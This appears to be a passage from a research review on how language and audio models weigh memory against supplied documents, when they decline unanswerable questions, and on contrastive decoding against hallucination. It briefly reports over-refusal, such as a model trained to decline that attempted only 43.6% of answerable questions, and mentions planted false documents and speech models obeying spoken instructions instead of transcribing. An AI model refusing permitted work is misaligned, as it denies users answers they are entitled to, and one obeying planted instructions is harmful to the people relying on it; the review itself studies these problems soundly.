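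Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head's role depends on the conflict. They gave Gemma 2B false claims about capitals, either as a single sentence or as a coherent passage. With the single sentence, removing any one of four heads raised the probability of the document's answer by 0.11 to 0.18, more than removing any other head did. With the coherent passage, removing two of these heads, one at a time, lowered that probability by 0.13 and 0.17.

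Removing more attention heads did not reliably restore the memorised answer after a model read a coherent false passage. Li and colleagues removed heads that had each helped when removed alone. The memorised answer's probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 with one head removed and 0.24 with three, but was only 0.14 with ten. Removing a head changes the input to later layers, which can change what the heads in those layers do.

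Their remedy, JuICE, uses only heads that have the desired effect in every kind of conflict tested, and it runs the model twice. The first run saves the outputs of those heads without changing anything. The second run adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, so edits to earlier heads cannot distort the signals used for later ones. This reversed most of the models' preference for the document, even with coherent passages. Someone still has to decide beforehand whether the model should follow its memory or the document.

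Bae and colleagues tried to use a model's internal vectors to detect and control whether it relies on its memory or the document. They trained a probe on factual questions and tested it on code, where its accuracy was close to chance in most layers but peaked at 80.65% in the 8-billion-parameter model. Using the probe to steer that model's vectors changed which source the model used in only 12.6% of the code tests.

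### When the document lacks the answer

A document that does not contain the answer, like a silent recording, gives a model nothing to base its answer on. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested this case in *DeclineCraft*, using the wiki for the video game Minecraft. They let 27 models search the wiki only as it stood on 31 March 2025, and asked 300 questions about features documented later and 700 that the old pages could answer.

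One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the old pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions, so a model should reply that it lacks the information. Without a search, Llama 3.3 70B answered 8. Qwen3 32B replied that the item did not exist and would provide 0 points. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it as an error, because the model has no information about what the developers have added since.

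| Search | Correctly declined (%) | Accuracy on answerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 24.3 |
| One search | 56.4 | 68.5 |
| Up to two more searches | 46.4 | 69.3 |

Passages on the right topic evidently help models notice that a fact is missing. Extra searches reduce this benefit somewhat and add little accuracy. GPT-OSS 120B at first declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The experiment does not separate the effect of the extra passages from the effect of the prompt asking whether the model had enough information.

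Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with declining correctly. Without a search, step-by-step reasoning significantly lowered the rate of correct refusals in eight of the 13 models that could be compared. Many responses that had admitted ignorance instead denied the question's premise. The prompt included no reminder that the game might contain newer items, and Thakur and colleagues did not test whether one would help.

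Training models to decline has a drawback, as it did for speech recognisers trained to stay silent. In one version of a 3-billion-parameter model, the rate of correct refusals rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

Commercial systems also differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports refusal rates of 11.1% for CustomGPT.ai, 3.3% for OpenAI's system and 0.2% for Gemini. All three were right at least 97% of the time when they answered. The paper appears to come from the company behind CustomGPT.ai. It is also impossible to tell from a refusal rate alone how many refusals were justified.

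Tests of refusal also depend on correct labels. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) describes a supposedly unanswerable task for which 27 systems had found relevant passages. A system with better search could lose marks for answering correctly. DeclineCraft reduces this risk by using features documented after a fixed date and checking the questions by hand.

### When should memory win?

A transcript should record what the speaker said, even if the speaker said that London is the capital of France. A summary should likewise report a document's claims accurately, even if they are false. But someone who asks for the capital of France wants the truth, so how much weight a model should give a document depends on where the document came from.

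Suppose a model's memory favours one person over another as head of a company by 20 to 1, and a document names the second person. A careful source might name the second person 98% of the time if that person were the head, and 1% of the time if the first person were. The evidence then favours the second person by 98 to 1, and the posterior favours them by 4.9 to 1. For a web page that anyone can edit, the figures might be 60% and 20%. The evidence then favours the second person by only 3 to 1, and the posterior favours the first by 6.7 to 1.

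The main argument for following documents by default is that facts change after training. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina's footballers, who were world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. Users can also check a document, but not what a model has memorised.

A model that relies too heavily on its memory can be very hard to correct. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reported that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, it rejected the fact that the year was 2025. Karpathy showed it news articles and images from that year, but it repeatedly called them fabricated, according to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended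 in 2024 and that it accepted the date once it had access to live information.

The model had reason to be somewhat suspicious, since people can fake articles and images. Its prior was harder to defend, because people use a model after its training data ends, often long after. It should have assigned a high probability to a later date even before Karpathy offered any evidence.

The argument for trusting memory is that a document may be mistaken or planted by an attacker, though memory protects users only when it is correct. All the documents in Jeripity Venkata's experiment were false, and most models accepted nearly all of them. Longpre and colleagues point out that relying on memory may give some protection against obviously false text. When they replaced a number or date in the document with a name, their model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions.

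Sun and colleagues argue that models should not default to trusting either the document or their memory. Repeating the passage in the prompt made models rely on it more, which improved results on tasks that depended on the passage but worsened them on tasks that depended on memory. Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, but has not tested this against an attacker.

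A model can also give both answers and explain that they conflict. Sun and colleagues treat this as the correct response when the instructions favour neither source. It lets a reader check further, but is less useful to a coding agent that must choose between an old function and a new one. The agent can often find out which one works by running the code.

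## Can the influence of the prior be reduced at decoding time?

Contrastive decoding tries to weaken a prior without retraining the model. At each step, the program runs the model twice, once with the real input and once with the input removed or damaged. A token that is still likely in the second run loses points, because the input seems to have had little to do with it. The score of a possible next token y is

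(1 + α) log p(y | input) − α log p(y | no input)

Both probabilities also depend on the text written so far, and α sets the strength of the contrast. Dividing by 1 + α does not change which token comes first, so the formula gives the same order as

log p(y | input) − [α / (1 + α)] × log p(y | no input)

By Bayes' rule, the first term already contains the log of the prior once. If the run without input measures that prior accurately, subtracting this share leaves 1/(1 + α) of it, which is half at α = 1 and a quarter at α = 3. The density-ratio method in speech recognition uses the same idea, but the program here removes only part of the old prior and adds no new language model. Meng and colleagues tuned a weight of 0.20 for a recogniser's internal language model, which corresponds to α = 0.25. Studies of chat models mostly use α = 1, a much stronger correction.

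### Cats, dogs and stray tokens

Suppose an audio model has to name the animal in a recording, and α is 1.

| Token | Probability with audio | Probability without audio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.40 | 0.50 | −1.14 |
| cat | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| a stray token | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00 |

Ordinary greedy decoding writes "dog". The audio made "cat" seven times as likely and "dog" slightly less likely, so contrastive decoding writes "cat".

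If the model's probabilities are accurate, this change makes the answer worse, because "dog" is right more often. The contrast helps when the prior has too much weight or does not suit the recording.

The stray token beats "dog" although the model gives it a very low probability. If its probability without audio were 0.00001, it would score 2.30 and beat "cat" too. Most methods therefore add a plausibility cut-off, which discards any token whose probability with the real input is less than some fraction of the top token's, often a tenth. Here the cut-off is 0.04, which removes the stray token but keeps "cat" and "dog".

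Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Logits* that the subtraction also penalises words such as "the" and "of", which are likely with or without a picture because grammar requires them. When they applied contrastive decoding to picture captions, the captions scored lower on standard measures of quality. They propose subtracting the model's attention weights instead of its token scores.

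### What to remove or damage

The methods differ mainly in what they change for the second run:

- Audio-aware decoding, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2025, leaves out the audio. Some versions use silence instead.
- Visual contrastive decoding, from 2023, adds noise to the picture until the details blur. Researchers have since done the same with audio.
- Instruction-based methods keep the input but add a misleading instruction, such as one to ignore the audio.
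- DoLa keeps the input and takes the second set of predictions from an earlier layer of the model.
- Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the document that a language model was given.

Only removing the input entirely gives something close to the prior in Bayes' rule. A noisy picture still contains evidence, so subtracting the scores it produces removes some of the evidence along with the prior. Context-aware decoding, which compares a language model's scores with and without a document, pushes the model towards the document whether or not it is true, so it should also give a false document more influence.

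Contrastive decoding runs the model a second time with the input altered or removed, then subtracts the second run's scores from the first's. Altering the input can work better than removing it when the alteration disrupts the information needed to answer the question. *Adaptive Perturbation Selection for Contrastive Audio Decoding* (Grace, Huo and Wang, 2026) tested 105 ways of altering a recording. For questions about which sound came first, playing the recording backwards in the second run raised Audio Flamingo 3's accuracy from 74.7% to 81.4%, while leaving out the audio raised it only to 76.7%. A reversed recording contains the same sounds in the wrong order, so the subtraction isolates the effect of order. The advantage of reversal is exaggerated because it was picked as the best of 105 alterations on the same questions, but the next three methods in the ranking also scrambled the order,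 so the pattern is unlikely to be luck. No alteration helped much with questions about the attributes of sounds.

### Long recordings

*Whisper-CD* (Ahn, Chae and colleagues, 2026) applies contrastive decoding to Whisper. It runs the model on three altered versions of each 30-second window: one with added noise, one replaced by silence, and one shifted seven seconds earlier. It then combines the three sets of scores and subtracts the result from the scores for the real audio. The table gives word error rates in percent.

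| Recordings | large-v3 | large-v3 with contrast | turbo | turbo with contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAAL (interviews with African American speakers) | 208.8 | 45.8 | 38.8 | 14.4 |
| Earnings-22 (company calls) | 520.9 | 57.1 | 33.3 | 16.2 |
| TED-LIUM (TED talks) | 66.4 | 25.6 | 12.9 | 10.1 |
| VoxPopuli (parliamentary speeches) | 45.0 | 19.9 | 30.6 | 25.7 |
| REV-16 (podcasts) | 173.7 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 14.8 |

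The very high starting error rates come from looping, which occurred because Ahn and colleagues gave the decoder its own earlier text as context and switched off the usual retries. They report that using earlier text raised large-v3's error rate by more than 190 percentage points on CORAAL and more than 500 on Earnings-22, so the rates without it must have been below about 19% and 21%. Leaving out the earlier text reduced large-v3's errors far more than contrastive decoding did, and it needs no extra computation. They wanted to keep the earlier text because it can also contain useful clues.

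The results for the turbo model are more encouraging, although the table slightly overstates them because it uses the best α for each dataset (1.0 on CORAAL, 0.5 on Earnings-22 and 1.5 on TED-LIUM). With α = 1 throughout, the rates were 14.4%, 17.7% and 11.7% respectively, still well below the starting point. Beam search with five candidates reached 22.7% on CORAAL but raised the rate on TED-LIUM to 17.5%, and it was slower.

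The choice of altered audio strongly affected the results. When Ahn and colleagues used only silence, the closest of the three to a pure prior, turbo's error rate fell to 19.0% on CORAAL but rose from 12.9% to 21.6% on TED-LIUM.

### Gains that depend on the model

*How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods on three audio chat models, with greedy decoding as the baseline and the same settings for every model. The "ignore audio" method applied the contrast only at steps where the model was uncertain. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on SAKURA, which tests the recognition of animals, emotions, gender and languages, and on MMAU and MMAR, which require more reasoning.

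| Model and test | Greedy | No audio | Noisy audio | "Ignore audio" | Earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, SAKURA | 69.6 | 82.7 | 77.6 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAU | 67.8 | 71.6 | 70.4 | 64.6 | 69.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, MMAR | 45.1 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 39.8 | 51.6 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio, SAKURA | 75.0 | 76.1 | 78.1 | 73.7 | 70.9 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio, MMAU | 62.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 63.0 | 59.7 |
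| DeSTA2.5-Audio, MMAR | 48.1 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 48.1 | 47.2 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, SAKURA | 74.2 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 73.0 | 67.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAU | 75.0 | 73.9 | 72.8 | 72.1 | 70.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, MMAR | 60.8 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 58.3 | 54.9 |

Qwen2.5-Omni gained the most because most of its errors were of the kinds that contrastive decoding corrected most often. In about 30% of its wrong answers it denied that there was any audio, and in another 36% it guessed or refused to answer. Averaged over the no-audio and noisy-audio methods, contrastive decoding corrected 41% of the denials and 34% of the guesses and refusals, but only about 20% of the answers that the model had stated confidently or supported with faulty reasoning. Almost all of the other two models' errors were of these last two kinds.

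Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Omni tends to begin with "Hmm" or "Sorry" in the second run, which has no audio, so the subtraction makes those openings less likely. Among answers that had denied the audio, 56% were correct after the contrast changed the first word, compared with 10.5% when the first word stayed the same. Qwen2.5-Omni's largest gain, from 22.6% to 52.0%, came on an emotion recognition test where nearly half of its errors were denials. Here contrastive decoding was removing a learned habit of apologising, whereas the usual worry is that a model invents sounds.

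This may also explain a disagreement between studies. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Contrastive Decoding*, found that audio-aware decoding slightly lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score on a version of MMAU, from 71.5% to between 70.4% and 71.0%. In Lin and colleagues' study, it raised the model's score from 67.8% to 71.6%. The scores with audio-aware decoding are almost the same in both studies, so Li and colleagues' set-up may have produced fewer denials to correct. Li and colleagues' own method smooths the recording over time for the second run, which weakens brief sounds such as a phone's ring. It acts mainly when the model is uncertain and attending to the audio. It raised the overall score to 73.2%, mostly through gains on music questions, while the score on speech fell by about a point.

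### Better grounding or different answers?

Many tests of contrastive decoding use yes-or-no questions about whether a sound or an object is present. A model that answers "yes" too often can score higher just by answering "no" more often.

Grace and colleagues tested Qwen2-Audio on questions where half the correct answers were "yes". The model said "yes" 90% of the time and scored 56.9%. Telling it to answer with exactly one word, yes or no, raised its accuracy to 67.9%, and adding a second run without the audio raised it by another 4.5 points. By the published figures, the second run lowered accuracy on sounds that were present from about 89% to 74% and raised accuracy on absent sounds from 47% to 71%. A different threshold for saying "yes" could produce the same changes without the model using the audio any better.

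The choice of score can hide this. Chang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *TAD*, compared real audio with silence and penalised "yes" when the real audio did little to favour it. They emphasise F1 with "no" as the answer to detect. On an evenly split test, a model that always answers "no" has an F1 of 67%. On questions about environmental recordings, ordinary audio-aware decoding at α = 1 raised Gemma-3n's F1 from 55.1% to 65.8% but lowered its accuracy from 66.2% to 55.7%.

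TAD's effect on Qwen2-Audio depended on which absent sounds the questions named. With randomly chosen sounds, TAD raised accuracy from 59.3% to 84.1%. With misleading ones, accuracy stayed at about 47%, although F1 rose from 28.1% to 49.4%.

The most detailed criticism of contrastive decoding concerns questions about pictures. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends a 2025 argument by Yin, Si and Wang that the gains on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures, are misleading. If contrastive decoding corrects hallucinations, it should push a wrong "yes" towards "no" and leave a right "yes" alone. Bendre and colleagues measured this push on about 3,700 questions to which LLaVA-1.5 7B had answered "yes", around 260 of them wrongly.

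Visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes". The size of the push hardly distinguished wrong answers from right ones, with an AUC of 0.52. Adding one fixed number to the score for "yes" on every question raised accuracy from 85.5% with greedy decoding to 86.9%, and beat all three contrastive methods tested. The number was chosen by trying many on the same questions, which gives it an advantage, but a fixed number contains no information about any picture.

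They also explain that the subtraction failed because the altered runs still contained much of the evidence, which therefore cancelled out. A probe could still tell whether the object was there from the run with the noisy picture (AUC 0.78) and from the run with a misleading instruction (AUC 0.94). They did not test leaving out the picture altogether, so this explanation may not apply to audio-aware decoding.

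For free-form captions, Bendre and colleagues separated the contrast from the plausibility cut-off. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the picture. Self-introspective decoding uses only the least informative parts of the picture in its second run.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with cut-off | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
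| Cut-off and visual contrastive decoding | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Cut-off and self-introspective decoding | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

The cut-off alone reduced invented objects because it stops sampling from picking unlikely words. Adding a contrast to it made the captions worse in five of the six cases. Plain greedy decoding did best everywhere, but Bendre and colleagues did not combine it with a contrast, so the table does not show whether a contrast could improve on it. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so the gains they found with audio cannot have come from moving away from sampling.

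### Checking the correction itself

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, agree that final scores can mislead, but find that some methods do push in the right direction. They gave models 2,000 pictures, each with a five-option question about which object it shows. They recorded the scores of all five options at the same step, before any cut-off. For a correct object g and a wrong object h, they calculate

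margin change = [score(g) − score′(g)] − [score(h) − score′(h)]

where score′ comes from the second run. A positive value means that the contrast favours the correct object. Saying "yes" more often cannot help here, because every option is an object.

The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5 7B on questions with one correct answer. Without any contrast, its accuracy was 71.1%. AvisC, like self-introspective decoding, changes which parts of the picture the second run uses.

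| Method | Pushes the right way (%) | Accuracy at α = 1 (%) | Accuracy at α = 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| Misleading instruction | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| Self-introspective decoding | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

Raising α makes the push larger without changing its direction, which helped the two methods that nearly always pushed in the right direction and hurt the other two. At α = 1, self-introspective decoding corrected 288 answers but made 81 correct answers wrong, while AvisC corrected 255 and made 15 wrong.

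This partly answers the critics. The CONCOR results support their case against adding noise to the picture but suggest that the idea can work with a better second run. On POPE-style questions, AvisC also increased correct "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% while reducing false ones from 8.1% to 7.0%. A shift towards "yes" or "no" cannot do both.

The gains may still be smaller than they look, because the answers in CONCOR were sampled. Suppose the second run were useless and gave all five options the same score. At α = 1, the contrast would then double the gaps between options, so sampling would pick the model's preferred option more often. Accuracy would rise on questions where the model already preferred the correct object, even though its greedy answers would not change. Comparing each method with greedy decoding would show how much of the improvement remains.

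Whether a method pushes in the right direction also depends on the model. With the 13-billion-parameter InstructBLIP, the misleading instruction pushed in the right direction on only 5.6% of questions and cut accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%. AvisC pushed in the right direction at least 92% of the time in every model and question format tested.

### Open-ended answers about sound

Multiple-choice tests count "I can't tell" as an error, even when it is the most honest answer. *MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 12,000 open-ended questions about 3,000 recordings of music, speech and other sounds. Half the questions include a false assumption about the recording, for example by asking how many times a cat meows when the only sound is a doorbell. The rest ask about related facts that the model may not know. A language model with web search checked each answer for unsupported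 claims, and answers that corrected the question or admitted uncertainty counted as good.

Soi and colleagues tested four contrastive methods on eight open models. Only audio-aware decoding reduced the overall hallucination rate in all eight. It lowered the rate from 74.8% to 56.0% for MiMo-Audio and from 50.5% to 32.8% for Kimi-Audio, but only from 36.1% to 35.9% for Qwen2.5-Omni. The other three methods were adding noise, telling the model to ignore the audio, and using an earlier layer. They changed the rate for these three models by less than 2.5 points in either direction, except that using an earlier layer lowered Kimi-Audio's rate by 4.6 points.

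Qwen2.5-Omni therefore gained the most in Lin and colleagues' tests and almost nothing on MISHAP-Bench. The scoring could be responsible, because suppressing "Hmm" and "Sorry" helps when the model has to choose an option, but admitting uncertainty is often the right answer there. Qwen2.5-Omni already declined to answer about three-quarters of the factual questions on speech and other sounds. Its small overall change also combines large changes in opposite directions. With audio-aware decoding, its hallucination rate on questions with false assumptions fell from 37.2% to 25.2% for speech but rose from 50.6% to 64.4% for other sounds.

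MiMo-Audio and Kimi-Audio also improved on the factual questions, even though a model cannot learn when a recording was made by paying more attention to it. They may have declined to answer more often, which would be an improvement on these questions, but the hallucination rate does not show whether they also declined questions they could have answered.

### Adding evidence instead

Another approach leaves the prior unchanged and uses the audio to settle close decisions. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method for speech LLMs, called LCAR. At each step, LCAR keeps only the tokens that are at least 55% as likely as the top one. It then averages the audio vectors, giving more weight to those that the model's last four layers attend to most, and passes the average through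 the layer that normally turns the model's internal vectors into token scores. This gives each token an acoustic score, and LCAR picks the remaining token with the highest one.

Kuang and colleagues wanted to correct four kinds of failure:

- translating or transliterating part of what someone said, often when the speaker mixes two languages
- obeying an instruction in the prompt or the recording, such as a spoken "please translate", instead of transcribing
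- repeating text that the audio does not support
- leaving out most of the speech

LCAR was tested on 8,800 such failures from four speech LLMs, collected using synthetic and real speech that mixes Mandarin and English. According to an automatic detector, it removed between 38.8% and 57.1% of them, depending on the model. The word error rate on ordinary English audiobooks changed by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

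Removing a failure usually did not produce a good transcript. Of the 3,997 cases that the detector passed as fixed, 28.8% became faithful transcripts and 52.0% became ordinary recognition errors. Most of the others still contained one of the four failures when checked more closely against the reference transcripts. About 13% of all the original failures became faithful transcripts. LCAR did better on synthetic speech, where 51.5% of the removed failures became faithful, than on real speech, where 17.3% did.

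The limit on candidates is essential. When Kuang and colleagues used the acoustic score to choose from the whole vocabulary, Qwen3-ASR's word error rate rose by more than 600 percentage points. With the limit, LCAR changed only 4% of tokens.

The acoustic score may matter less. LCAR removed 53.1% of 800 failures by Qwen3-ASR. Choosing among the same candidates with DoLa's comparison of layers, which doesn't measure the sound separately, removed 46.0%. Some of the benefit may come simply from replacing the decoder's first choice, since one different token early on can stop the model from translating the speech or repeating itself. Choosing at random among the same candidates would show how much.
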